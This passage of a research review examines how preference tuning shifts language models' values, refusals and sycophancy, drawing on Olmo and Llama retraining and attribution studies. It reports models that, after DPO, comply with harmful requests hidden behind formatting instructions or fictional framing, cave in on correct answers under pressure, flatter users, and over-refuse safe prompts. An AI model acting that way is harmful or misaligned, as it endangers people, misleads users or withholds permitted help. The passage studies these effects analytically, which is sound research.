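| Climate change | +20, −18, −1 | +1, −10, +10 | +27, −24, −3 |

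They describe this as minimal to no drift, which seems too strong for some of the entries. The neutral share also falls in all nine cells, by between 5 and 24 points. Whether that share shifts to support or opposition depends on the algorithm. On immigration and climate change, PPO and SimPO shift nearly all of it to support, while DPO shifts most of it to opposition, even though all three used the same pairs.

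Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat makes models neutral because many of its answers come from GPT-3.5, which tended to refuse too much or avoid taking sides. If these figures are for a model first trained on WildChat, as seems likely, preference tuning may have partly undone a habit of giving noncommittal answers. That would be a general tendency much like refusing less, seen in a test not designed to measure refusal. But a willing, balanced essay on immigration also counts as neutral, and the judge had no separate category for refusals, so the figures can't show how much of the fall in neutral answers came from fewer refusals and how much from fewer balanced essays.

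### Pairs that differ in quality and pairs that differ in values

Bhatia and colleagues suspected that the changes were small because of the datasets. In UltraFeedback, the chosen and rejected answers often differ in style or tone but take the same stance, so the model learns little about which stance to take.

A larger Qwen model wrote two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. The supporting answer was always the chosen one in one version of the dataset, and the opposing answer was in the other. When the supporting answers were chosen, DPO raised the Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15, while PPO did not raise it. When the opposing answers were chosen, DPO moved the model only part of the way toward opposition, which had been rare after SFT and did not become its main stance. Preference tuning can therefore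 teach a particular position when the pairs isolate it, but the result depends on the algorithm and on the model's stance before tuning.

This partly reconciles the two studies. Olmo 3's developers deliberately increased the contrast between chosen and rejected answers. When they first updated their older pipeline for judged pairs, they used strong models for most of the answers and saw no improvement, which they attributed to the chosen and rejected answers having become too alike. They then made sure every prompt had an answer from a weaker model, and used the worst answer as the rejected one. More than 22,000 of Olmo's preference prompts come from UltraFeedback, but the answers are new and presumably differ more in quality than the originals.

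The developers wanted good answers to beat bad ones, but a wider gap in quality is not the same as a wider gap in values. If the weaker models' bad answers included many pointless refusals, Olmo would have learned to refuse less without anyone intending it. If the good answers also showed more candour or care, Olmo would have learned those qualities from the same pairs.

The tests also measure different things. A model can stop refusing requests for textbook chapters without changing its stance on abortion, so a large change in the Olmo test could leave the other study's profiles almost unchanged. A ranking can also register a small change if it is consistent across many contests, while an average stance shows the change at its actual size. Both findings can be right if preference tuning on ordinary data changes how willing a model is to go along with requests but leaves most of its opinions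 as they were after SFT.

A result from an older model suggests that preference tuning may change particular values as well as a general tendency to refuse. *RoleConflictBench* (2025) gives models situations in which two social roles conflict, and records which value prevails. In the family domain, the share for benevolence was 37% in the base version of OLMo 2, 64% after SFT and 83% in the finished chat model. In the occupation domain, the share for security rose from 55% to 82% with SFT, then fell to 78% in the finished model. Choosing between two roles doesn't obviously involve refusing anything, so the 19-point rise in benevolence after SFT looks more like a change in a value. But the finished model had been through both DPO and reinforcement learning, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

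### Answers that other models wrote

What Olmo 3 learned from preference tuning could be specific to its kind of training pipeline, because the answers in its preference data came largely from other models. The judged pairs drew on a pool of 23 open models. Practitioners call such data off-policy, whereas in on-policy data the model being trained writes both answers itself. Off-policy pairs may compare two answers that the model would never have given.

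Sun, Conmy and Engels used DPO to train Olmo's SFT checkpoint on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, where the chosen answer is generally the safer one. The model became less safe. Their explanation is that even the chosen answers were much less safe than what Olmo would have written on its own, so learning to prefer them made the model's behaviour worse.

The direction of a change can also depend on which models wrote the answers in the preference data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. During DPO, the rate rose from 12% to 32% in Olmo 3 but fell slightly in Tülu 3, a model based on Llama 3.1 whose preference data included some on-policy answers. When the researchers retrained Tülu 3 from its SFT checkpoint on the same prompts, with new chosen answers from Qwen3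 32B and new rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B, the rate more than doubled.

They then trained 15 versions of Olmo with different pairs of teachers, each pair from one model family. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates of caving in explained 76% of the variation in the student's rate. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen answers in half of Olmo's data, caves in 22.5 times as often as the small model that wrote the rejected ones. SFT on the chosen answers alone raised the student's rate less than half as much as DPO did, so the student seems to learn the difference between its teachers more than the habits of the teacher that wrote the chosen answers.

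If refusal spreads in the same way, Olmo refuses less after DPO because the models that wrote its chosen answers refuse less than the models that wrote its rejected ones. If another developer used models that refuse equally often, preference tuning might change nothing, or it might change the tuned model's values without changing how often it refuses. It would be easy to check whether Olmo's source models differ by running them on the preference prompts and counting refusals. Until someone does this, the Olmo result is weak evidence that preference tuning in general makes models refuse less.

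The objection is weaker against the claim that values and refusals move together. Llama 3 and Qwen3 models didn't write the answers in UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF either, as both datasets are older than the models, and stances moved much less with those datasets. Off-policy data therefore isn't enough by itself to rearrange a model's values. But the teachers could cause values and refusals to shift at the same time in another way. A large model and a small one differ in candour, caution, answer length and readiness to refuse, and a student that learns to resemble one and not the other could acquire each of these differences separately. Neither account of the dispute would then be quite right, because the changes would have a common source in the data without one causing the other.

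### What comparing checkpoints leaves open

A before-and-after comparison records only the two endpoints, so the original test may not show whether DPO taught Olmo only to give less weight to protecting vulnerable people or only to refuse less. The first change would make Olmo refuse fewer requests that might hurt vulnerable people, so values with high refusal scores would lose contests and the ranking would shift towards values that a refusal seldom serves. The second would shift the ranking in much the same way, because the requests Olmo stopped refusing would include many that might hurt vulnerable people. The refusal-free test rules out refusal as the only thing that changed, but it doesn't show whether the change in refusal or the change in values came first, or whether one caused the other.

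The comparison also covers only one training run. Ettinger and colleagues trained many candidates with different learning rates, amounts of data and length limits, then picked the DPO checkpoint partly by chatting with the candidates and judging the feel of their answers. This could easily favour a model that rarely refuses, even if the typical candidate refused more. Sun, Conmy and Engels checked that their rankings were stable, but this only covers uncertainty in the test, not how much the values would differ if someone repeated the training.

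A released checkpoint differs from the previous one in many other ways. During the same stage, Olmo 3 became more sycophantic and better at a range of tasks, and either change could affect where a judge places its answers. To find out which part of the data changed the model's values, researchers have to repeat the tuning from the same SFT checkpoint and change one thing at a time, as Sun, Conmy and Engels did when they reversed the labels on some pairs and removed half of other datasets.

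## Tracing the change to training examples and retraining

The most reliable way to find out what a single preference pair contributed to a change is to retrain the model without it, but doing this for each of hundreds of thousands of pairs would take too much compute. Data attribution instead estimates each pair's contribution. Researchers can then remove the pairs with the highest estimates, or swap their labels, and retrain once to see whether the behaviour goes away.

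### Scoring pairs by activation differences

Frank Xiao of the California Institute of Technology and Santiago Aranguri of Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, score pairs using activations, the numbers a model computes while reading text. In Goodfire's attribution study, they give the SFT checkpoint a prompt followed by an answer, record the activations at one layer for every token of the answer, and take the average, written $\bar a$. The score of a training pair $d$ is then

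$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{v_{\text{behaviour}} \cdot v_d}{\|v_{\text{behaviour}}\|\,\|v_d\|}, \qquad v_{\text{behaviour}} = \bar a(p, r_1) - \bar a(p, r_0), \qquad v_d = \bar a(p_d, r_d^{+}) - \bar a(p_d, r_d^{-})$$

Here $p$ is a test prompt, $r_0$ is the model's answer before DPO and $r_1$ is its answer after. For the training pair, $p_d$ is the prompt, $r_d^{+}$ is the chosen answer and $r_d^{-}$ is the rejected one. The first difference points from the old answer to the new one, and the second points from the rejected answer to the chosen one. The score is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

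This score measures resemblance, ignores the size of the differences, and is computed without training on the pair. In Im and Li's equation, a pair's influence also depends on how similar the two prompts are. The score reflects that similarity only indirectly, because the activations on an answer partly depend on the prompt before it. A high score is therefore a reason to retrain without the pair, and the retraining provides the evidence of whether the pair contributed to the change.

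### A harmful behaviour with a narrow trigger

Xiao and Aranguri applied the method to OLMo 2 7B, from the generation before Olmo 3. Its preference data has 378,341 pairs. For each prompt, the developers collected answers from a pool of 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them. The top-graded answer became the chosen one, and one picked at random from the rest became the rejected one.

After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests when the user attached a harmless instruction about the form of the answer, such as a limit on its length. Xiao and Aranguri took 120 prompts of this kind from real conversations and sampled 100 answers to each. A judge model rated 7.63% of the answers harmful. Without the attached instruction, the model almost never complied, and the SFT checkpoint almost never complied in either case. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the rate was 25%.

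The researchers generated 8,000 harmful requests and kept the 150 that drew harmful answers only from the DPO model, and only when an instruction was attached. They averaged the behaviour vectors for these requests and ranked every training pair against that average. The highest-ranked pairs were mostly requests for crude comedy, explicit fiction or mockery, often with detailed instructions about tone and format. In each case the chosen answer complied and the rejected one declined. These pairs may be the source of the trigger, since they rewarded compliance on prompts full of formatting instructions.

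They then retrained from the SFT checkpoint with altered data. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer when an instruction was attached, and how often it refused safe prompts from XSTest.

| Preference data | Harmful answers | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | near 0% | 14.4% |
| All pairs | 7.63% | 6.8% |
| 30,000 random pairs removed | 6.67% | 8.8% |
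| 30,000 traced pairs removed | 2.86% | 9.2% |
| 30,000 random pairs reversed | 4.96% | 10.8% |
| 30,000 traced pairs reversed | 1.66% | 11.2% |

Removing the traced pairs reduced the behaviour by 63%, compared with 13% for random pairs, so the method finds pairs that contribute to the behaviour. Much of the effect comes from a small part of the data. A language model ranked the pairs by how much more toxic the chosen answer was than the rejected one, and removing the top 3,000, less than 1% of the dataset, lowered the rate to 3.48%.

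The results are less consistent for smaller changes to the data. Removing the top 12,000 traced pairs brought the rate down to 3.30%, but reversing the same pairs brought it down only to 6.33%. If the contributions of pairs simply added up, reversing a pair would have twice the effect of removing it. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that reversal needs a minimum number of pairs to work. The difference could also be noise, because their error margins cover variation among test prompts but not between training runs.

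### One general shift or two separate changes

The narrow trigger is evidence that the model did not become uniformly less likely to refuse. If it had, it should also have complied with the same requests when no instruction was attached.

But a uniform change in the tendency to comply can change compliance rates by different amounts. Suppose the log-odds of complying, which the logistic function converts to a probability, start at −5 for harmful requests with an instruction attached and at −9 for the same requests without one. The compliance rates are then 0.7% and 0.01%, and both look like near-perfect refusal. If DPO adds 2.5 to the log-odds on every request, the rates become 7.6% and 0.15%. A tester would report a narrow trigger, although the tendency to comply had increased equally in both cases.

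Xiao and Aranguri checked how specific their averaged vector was by adding it to the SFT checkpoint's activations as the model wrote. At twice the vector's normal strength, harmful answers rose from 0% to 29% when an instruction was attached and hardly rose without one. They conclude that the vector captures the triggered behaviour and not harmfulness in general. The same arithmetic weakens this conclusion, since adding 4.1 to the log-odds of a harmful answer on every request would give 29% with an instruction and 0.7% without one. Comparing the probability of a refusal before and after DPO on requests without an instruction would be a better check, because it could reveal a change too small to show up in 100 sampled answers.

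Goodfire also grouped ordinary user prompts by how the model's answers to them had changed. The DPO model answered some harmful requests that the SFT checkpoint had refused, both with and without a formatting instruction attached, so the rise in compliance was not limited to prompts with that instruction.

The fall in over-refusal is better evidence for a general shift. Refusals on XSTest's 250 safe prompts fell from 36 (14.4%) to 17 (6.8%), and those prompts have little to do with crude comedy. The exact size of the drop is uncertain, because all 24 models that Xiao and Aranguri retrained on altered pairs refused more safe prompts than the model trained on the original data. Even the one retrained with only 3,000 random pairs removed refused 8.0%, so the original run's rate may have been low by chance. But none of the 24 refused more than 11.2%, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole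 drop.

Reversing labels at random shows what caused that fall. Each reversed pair roughly cancels a similar pair with its original label, so reversing 30,000 of 378,341 pairs weakens the dataset's average training signal by about 16%. Everything DPO teaches should therefore weaken somewhat. Harmful answers did become rarer, over-refusal rose to 27 of 250 prompts, and accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 72.5% to 68.5%.

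Reversing the traced pairs instead raised over-refusal to 28 prompts, one more than reversing random pairs did, and cut the rate of harmful answers to a third of that with random reversals. If the traced pairs had mainly taught a general tendency to comply, reversing them should have raised over-refusal much more. The triggered compliance seems to depend heavily on a limited set of pairs, whereas the fall in over-refusal comes from the dataset as a whole, which suggests two partly separate changes. However, each condition had only one run, and standard errors on XSTest were about two percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in over-refusal.

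Another experiment connects the behaviour to the models that wrote the answers. Xiao and Aranguri identified the four models whose chosen answers were most over-represented among the top-ranked pairs, and removed every pair containing an answer from any of them. The rate of harmful answers fell to 2.33%. This change was much less targeted, since those four models had written the chosen answers in about 99,000 pairs, over a quarter of the data. The result agrees with the earlier finding on sycophancy that a model trained with DPO picks up differences between the models that wrote its training answers.

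### Predicting what Olmo 3's data will teach

Attribution starts from a behaviour that someone has already noticed. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) instead tried to predict changes in behaviour from the data before training. They studied Dolci, the roughly 260,000 preference pairs used to tune Olmo 3, mostly by training Llama 3.1 8B on it.

Their main tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into features, each ideally corresponding to one recognisable concept. They grouped features that tend to occur together and measured how much more often each group appeared in chosen answers than in rejected ones. They then trained the model and measured how much more often each group appeared in its answers than before. Predictions based on the first measurement matched the changes with an R² of 0.9, accounting for 90% of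 the variation between groups.

Goodfire's public announcement of this work, *Predictive Data Debugging*, gives the same figure prominently and invites readers to sign up for Silico, the product that uses the method. Goodfire therefore has a commercial interest in the result, which is narrower than the announcement makes it sound. The test prompts came from Dolci, so they resembled the training data. The feature groups that stand out across the whole dataset concern things like formatting, tone and stock phrases of refusal, not values. R² fell to 0.58 when Bhalla and colleagues predicted how answers to particular kinds of prompt would change.

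A good fit also doesn't show which of the two accounts is right. If one general change, such as refusing less, shifts many features together, a method that predicts that change correctly will seem to predict all of them. Sun and colleagues had this problem with Olmo 3. Their predictions reached a rank correlation of 0.741, probably by capturing the change in refusal.

Bhalla and colleagues provide more useful evidence here. They tested refusal before and after DPO in four models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. After DPO, the models refused fewer harmful requests, fewer ordinary harmless ones and fewer harmless ones that sound dangerous. The broad-trait account would lead us to expect fewer refusals of harmless requests, though Bhalla and colleagues call this result surprising. The same pattern appears in OLMo 2, and these tests also show it in Llama models, one of which was trained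 on the preference data from Tülu 3 rather than Dolci.

Many of the pairs linked to weaker safeguards use a fictional or hypothetical setting to make a harmful request seem legitimate, and the chosen answer complies while the rejected one refuses. Xiao and Aranguri found the same weakness in Olmo 3 7B. On a group of harmful role-play prompts they identified by clustering, the share of harmful answers rose from 39.3% to 70.0% during DPO. A general fall in refusals may therefore be much steeper for requests that resemble the pairs responsible.

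Refusals of harmful and harmless requests don't have to rise and fall together. Bhalla and colleagues also tried reward shaping, which adds a term to the training objective that favours or penalises a chosen concept, in this case refusal. Only this method fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests while keeping refusals of harmless ones low. So the joint fall results from training on these datasets in the usual way, and the models' internal structure doesn't make it unavoidable.

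### Lessons confined to one kind of prompt

Flattery followed a different pattern. The model's scores on general tests of sycophancy were already high before DPO and stayed about the same afterwards. But it now praised users who asked pseudo-profound or nonsensical questions about physics, where the SFT checkpoint had replied neutrally. Bhalla and colleagues found a cluster of pairs that rewarded such praise, but little other data that clearly rewarded sycophancy. The model seems to have learnt to flatter people about this kind of question in particular, because learning to please people in general should have made it more flattering about other subjects too.

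The result seems to conflict with the earlier finding that sycophantic agreement more than doubled in Olmo 3, but both could be true because the tests used different models and measured different kinds of sycophancy. A model may learn from one part of the data to give in under pressure, and from another to praise bad physics.

Some preference pairs in Dolci involve an odd genre of crude fan fiction, with a story as the chosen answer and a refusal as the rejected one. After DPO the model wrote these stories more readily, and some of the increase remained when Bhalla and colleagues removed the matching pairs and retrained. They suspect that other fan fiction in the preference data also contributed, and they found a larger cluster of similar stories in the SFT data. A general decline in refusals would also explain the remaining increase, because the model would then write the stories without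 having seen any pair about them. The best intervention did not reduce the behaviour by a statistically reliable amount, so these results cannot show which explanation is right.

They also planted a habit to test whether the methods could find and remove it. They rewrote answers to 5% of the SFT prompts to mention goblins, and made new preference pairs for 5% of the DPO prompts in which only the chosen answer mentioned them. The trained model brought up goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated test questions. A habit found in a small part of the data can therefore appear in many unrelated answers, at least when nothing in the data opposes it. Refusal is a harder case because real datasets contain some examples that favor refusing and others that favor complying.

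The Allen Institute for AI, which built Olmo, published its own account of this work in September (Ai2, 2026). Ai2 is more cautious than Goodfire on one point, crediting Goodfire with tracing "part of the regression" in safety to particular pairs. But it relays Goodfire's findings, quotes Goodfire's researchers and reports no replication. It also says that preference training made Olmo more willing to write the strange fan fiction, whereas Bhalla and colleagues describe measurements from Llama 3.1 8B trained on Olmo's data. Ai2 has an interest in the result, since it uses the study to argue for fully open models like its own. The best independent support comes from Sun, Conmy and Engels, who used a different test and found that Olmo 3 became less safe during DPO.

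### Retraining Olmo 3 on altered data

Sun, Conmy and Engels also retrained Olmo 3, starting from the released SFT checkpoint. One comparison in *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* used about 16,000 of Olmo's preference pairs twice, once with the original labels and once with every label reversed.

Reversing the labels exactly reverses the update at the first training step, but the two models did not go on to change by similar amounts in opposite directions. The values with high refusal scores rose clearly with reversed labels, while the changes with the original labels were smaller and harder to predict. Sun, Conmy and Engels conclude that it is easier to make this checkpoint safer than to undo what it has already learnt.

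A general tendency could produce the same asymmetry without any resistance from earlier training. Suppose the SFT checkpoint refuses 20% of the test requests. Raising the log-odds of refusal by 1 brings the rate to 40%, while lowering them by 1 brings it to 8%, so equal changes in log-odds move the rate by 20 and 12 percentage points. The run with reversed labels fits the broad-trait account well, because refusal scores describe most of the change. The run with the original labels provides weaker evidence, perhaps because 16,000 pairs taught too little; training on the full dataset produced larger changes.

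Other runs left out half of a dataset. The model card that xiaoqingsun004 posted for *Olmo-HH-Helpful* describes DPO on 52,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. It also lists four versions trained on only the top or bottom half of those pairs, ranked by how far they favoured gender equity or methodical rigour. The full dataset made Olmo less safe, and the less safe half made it even less safe. Similarly, when Sun, Conmy and Engels used SFT on a sample of WildChat conversations, training on only the safer half made the model safer than training on the whole sample did.

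Removing the opposing examples made the change larger, so they do have some effect. But training on the opposing half alone produced weaker and less predictable changes. If the effects of the examples simply averaged, one might have expected a clear change in the other direction. One possible reason is that the bottom half of a sorted list need not oppose the top half. If 70% of the pairs favour a change, the bottom half still contains 20 pairs in favour for every 30 against, and these largely cancel out.

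Training on buggy code gave a more surprising result. The card for *Olmo-Code-Bug-54k*, by xiaoqingsun004, describes DPO on pairs of programs in which the incorrect one is the chosen answer. Some of Olmo's safety-related values fell afterwards, although the pairs were about ordinary programming. If the pairs contained no refusals, they can't have directly taught the model to refuse less. They also didn't compare care for vulnerable people with anything else. The result fits best with a factor broader than refusal, such as general caution or conscientiousness, which training on poor work in one area can lower in others.

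### When the model's own answer is safer than both

Training on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF made Olmo less safe, even though the labels favored the safer answers. Sun, Conmy and Engels attribute this to Olmo's own answers, which were usually safer than even the chosen ones.

The DPO loss allows this. Suppose that before training Olmo gives its own careful answer 97% of the time, something like the chosen answer 2% of the time and something like the rejected one 1% of the time, and that the last two are both unsafe. After training, the figures might be 87%, 12% and 1%. The chosen answer has gone from twice as likely as the rejected one to 12 times as likely, as the labels require, but unsafe answers have risen from 3% to 13%. The model could reach the same ratio, and the same loss, by cutting the chosen answer to 0.24% and the rejected one to 0.02%, which would make it safer.

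The quality of Olmo's own answers explains how the model could get worse, but not why training made it worse. If the model had learnt from each pair that safer is better, and had applied this generally, its own answers should have become even safer. A comment on Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, raises the same difficulty about how often Olmo mentions that it may be in a test. The comment argues that the effect of DPO should depend on how often the chosen answers do this compared with the rejected ones, not on the absolute frequency. When a released checkpoint changes in the opposite direction to the one this comparison predicts, something else must be responsible, such as the particular prompts or other features of the chosen answers.

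The result of the harmlessness run is hard to explain on either account. Its training pairs favoured the safer answer, so they should have made the model more inclined to refuse if preference tuning teaches a general tendency, or taught it to avoid harm if tuning teaches particular values. Both predictions assume that the model learns from the difference between the two answers in a pair, and the model changed in the opposite direction from both.

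Each account can be revised to fit the evidence. Perhaps most of the chosen answers in this dataset engage with the request, and the model learnt to engage where it used to decline. Or perhaps the chosen answers are better in some other way, such as being more conversational, and the model learnt that. Repeating the run with randomly assigned labels would help narrow down the cause. If the model still became less safe, the cause would be exposure to these answers rather than the preference between them. Otherwise, the labels must have taught it something other than safety.

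The result also shows that attribution by activation differences can mislead. In this dataset, the difference in activations between chosen and rejected answers points towards safety, so a pair would tend to receive a negative score for a harmful behaviour even though training on such pairs produced it.

### Why the opposing examples lose

Even when removing the top-ranked pairs works, the ranking doesn't explain why the model learnt from those pairs and not from the ones that taught the reverse. Any ranking has a highest-scoring and a lowest-scoring example, whatever the behaviour. When Olmo 3 validated a user's psychosis, the preferred response complied in the highest-scoring pair and refused in the lowest-scoring one.

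OLMo 2's data is just as two-sided. The five highest-ranked pairs in Goodfire's study score between 0.57 and 0.59, and the five lowest score between −0.57 and −0.63. Both groups consist largely of requests for crude, sexual or mocking material, many of them fictional, and differ mainly in which answer was preferred. The scores of all the pairs form a roughly bell-shaped curve centred near zero, so a developer could not have predicted from the distribution that training would make the model more compliant.

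One explanation, from the broad-trait account, is that the dataset as a whole pushed the model more towards compliance than towards refusal, and the model learnt the net effect. The halved datasets give this some support, because removing the examples that pushed in one direction strengthened the model's tendency in the other.

But compliance could also rise if the pairs that reward complying and the pairs that reward refusing were perfectly balanced, provided that each kind affected only requests similar to its own. Suppose the model complies with 0.7% of harmful requests at first. Half of the requests resemble pairs that reward complying, and training adds 2.5 to their log-odds of compliance. The other half resemble pairs that reward refusing, and training subtracts 2.5. Compliance rises to 7.6% in the first half and falls to 0.06% in the second, so the average rises to 3.8%. Both kinds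 of pairs shift the log-odds equally, but those that reward refusing barely lower the average because the model already refused almost all of the requests they affect.

Removing the lowest-ranked pairs, which favour refusal, would help distinguish these explanations. If the model learns an overall balance between complying and refusing, compliance should increase on harmful requests of every kind. If it learns separate lessons about particular kinds of request, compliance should increase mainly on requests like those in the removed pairs.

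## Tests in which a value and a surface feature are pulled apart

Retraining on altered data can show which pairs a model learnt from. But if each of those pairs both rewards compliance and favours some value, retraining can't show which of the two the model learnt. An experimenter who writes the examples can find out by making two features occur together in training and separately in the test.

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) separates moral values from features of style. Suppose that in every example so far, a user has chosen an AI assistant that uses formal language and avoids harming people (non-maleficence) over one that uses informal language and weighs who gains and who loses (justice). A model reads her choices and has to predict her next one, between non-maleficence in informal language and justice in formal language. Her past choices fit either prediction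 equally well, so the model's answer depends on whether it gives more weight to the value or the style.

The score is the deep value generalisation rate (DVGR). If $v_1$ and $s_1$ are the value and the style the user has always preferred, and $v_2$ and $s_2$ are the alternatives, then over $K$ test questions

$$\text{DVGR} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{prediction}_i = (v_1, s_2)\big]$$

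where the bracketed term counts 1 if the model predicts the option that keeps the value and 0 if it predicts the option that keeps the style. Random guessing would give about 0.5. A rate below 0.5 means that the model followed the style more often than the value.

### Nine models that followed the style

The benchmark covers 11 values. Six are duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, such as honesty and repairing past wrongs, and five are social values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as tradition and security. Ashkinaze and colleagues combined them with 20 style preferences and set the choices in eight fields, including healthcare and law. They gave each model 12,000 questions, each preceded by up to 40 example choices.

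The average rate across nine models was 0.30, so they predicted the style-matching option about 70% of the time. Scores ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, all below 0.5. Size made no consistent difference. The smaller model scored higher in three of five comparisons within a model family, and the average gap was 0.07. Llama 3 scored 0.37 with 8 billion parameters and 0.24 with 70 billion, but the larger of the two Gemini models scored higher. All nine models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones might behave differently.

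On a smaller set of questions, telling the models to go by the user's underlying values raised the rate only slightly, from 0.30 to 0.33. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25, perhaps because their written reasoning often focused on the style.

Ashkinaze and colleagues ran three checks with human participants. Crowdworkers distinguished values from style preferences with 91% accuracy, excluding neutral ratings and style preferences that were not in the final 20. Other participants, who were told which value a user preferred, predicted in 91% of trials that she would choose the option with that value. Another group, given descriptions of the value and style each option combined, matched them correctly in 98% of trials. The written options therefore convey the intended values.

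But people didn't do the main task in any of these checks, so there is no human score to compare with 0.30. Someone who has watched a user pick the formal assistant 40 times in a row might reasonably predict that the user will pick the formal one again. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that the value-aligned prediction isn't always the reasonable one.

Models scored 95% and 99% on the second and third checks, about as well as people. Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that models can recognise values when someone names them, but struggle to infer which value lies behind a series of choices. The checks were also easier because they kept the original pairing and included no history of stylistic choices favouring the other option. In the main task, a model could have inferred the value correctly and still given more weight to the style. Naming the user's preferred value in the main task, with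 the swapped options, would help separate these explanations.

It is also unclear how much the models learnt from the examples. The rate was 0.31 with the fewest examples and 0.30 with 40, so either a few examples are enough or part of the result comes from what models already assume about users. Each value appeared on both the preferred and the rejected side, but the published procedure lists the two sides of each style preference in only one order. If the benchmark kept that order, its users always preferred, for example, frequent feedback to minimal feedback. A model that assumed everyone likes frequent feedback would then score low without having learnt anything from the examples. Testing the models with no examples would show how much of the result comes from such assumptions.

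### Why the benchmark bears on preference tuning only by analogy

These models were not retrained; they only read the preferences as examples in a prompt. The test measured how well they predicted a stranger's choices, but after preference tuning, what matters is how the model itself answers. The value and the style also always went together in the examples, whereas real preference data contain exceptions. A model that scored low might still learn the value if it were trained on the same choices.

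Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that the results test inductive bias, meaning how a model tends to generalise when its data don't settle the answer. Formality may be easier to detect than non-maleficence. If so, training could favour it, as in the earlier two-feature example, but they left training experiments to future work.

The differences between values fit this explanation. The rate reached 0.51 for tradition and 0.42 for universalism (concern for everyone's welfare), and was lowest for fidelity and self-improvement. Models were more likely to follow values they rated as distinct from others, and less likely to follow values they rated as widely held. This is an exploratory correlation, but it suggests that how easily a model can tell a value apart from others may matter more than how deep the value is.

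### Reward models trained on real preference pairs

Evidence from reward models is closer to preference tuning, because these models are trained on preference pairs. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of pairs, and three chat models acting as judges. It changed one feature of an answer at a time: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness.

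For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each one to exaggerate the feature. GPT-4o then rewrote that version to remove the feature, so both answers in the comparison had been rewritten. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. For vagueness, the three judges were the researchers themselves, because many of the questions needed expert knowledge.

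Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons. The models preferred the longer answer 60.1% of the time, and people 33.7%. The models preferred the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, and people 20.9%. They disagreed on more than half of the jargon pairs, compared with about 49% if each had chosen independently at those rates. The models' preferences on these pairs would therefore be little help in guessing what people preferred.

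The reward models over-rewarded only some features. They preferred the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did, and chose the sycophantic answer somewhat less often than people did. The chat models used as judges preferred the sycophantic answer in about 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. One of these judges, GPT-4o, also graded the answers in OLMo 2's preference data, so a judge's bias toward sycophantic answers could enter a dataset before any training starts.

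Jargon is the most useful case for the dispute about refusal. In a sample of the reward models' training data, the answer with jargon was preferred in 54.4% of the pairs where only one answer contained it. This slight imbalance probably arose because jargon often accompanies expertise. When Bharadwaj and colleagues isolated the jargon, people mostly disliked it, but the reward models still chose the answer with jargon almost half the time. The models seem to have learned to reward jargon partly for the quality that usually comes with it.

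Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on up to 1,000 new pairs per feature, in which the rejected answer had the exaggerated feature and the chosen one did not. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. It rose by about four or five points for structure and sycophancy, which is within the margin of error. The researchers attribute those rises to overcorrection, since the models had not previously over-rewarded either feature. Adding pairs to make a model refuse less could overcorrect in the same way if the model didn't already refuse too much.

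### Whether refusal is like formality

Neither study included refusal among its features, so what they imply for the dispute depends on whether refusal is a surface feature. Formality almost certainly is one, because a formal answer that avoids harm will still avoid harm when rewritten informally.

Refusal can be a surface feature for one request and not for another. One of the possible answers about the borrowed car refused while still respecting the user's autonomy. But if someone asks how to get into a neighbour's email account, the model can protect the neighbour's privacy only by withholding the method, so declining is how it expresses that value.

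Refusal would also fail one of the criteria that Ashkinaze and colleagues used to select style preferences, because they favoured ones on which people would be evenly split, with neither side clearly better. Most people would think it clearly worse to refuse the question about killing a Python process than to answer it. People often disagree about refusals, as *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found among annotators judging refusals on safety grounds. But someone who objects to a refusal usually thinks the model did something wrong, and few people think that about informal language. The disagreement would also complicate repeating the reward-model experiment with refusals, because a majority vote of three people could hide it.

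The wording of a refusal is more plausibly a surface feature than the act of refusing. *Refuse without Refusal* separately tested the two parts of a typical refusal: the stock sentence ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and the reason that follows it. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning, not preference tuning, to train base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 answers to harmful requests, and varied only the form of those 256 answers.

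The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column is the share of requests the model complied with on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

| Form of the safety answers | Complied with safe XSTest prompts | Complied with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence, then reason | 39% | 2% |
| Stock sentence only | 48% | 3% |
| Reason, then stock sentence | 60% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2% |
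| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44% | 2% |

The model trained only on reasons still declined nearly all the harmful requests, typically by explaining the danger and giving no instructions, and it refused far fewer harmless ones. On a second set of harmful requests, however, it complied with 6%, compared with 2% for the model trained on the stock sentence and the reason. A fixed opening that contained no refusal did almost as much damage as the stock sentence, so the repetition seems to matter as well as the meaning. The stock sentence is therefore much like formality, and the model can decline without it. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found a related shortcut in safety classifiers, which partly treat refusal wording as a sign that an answer is harmless.

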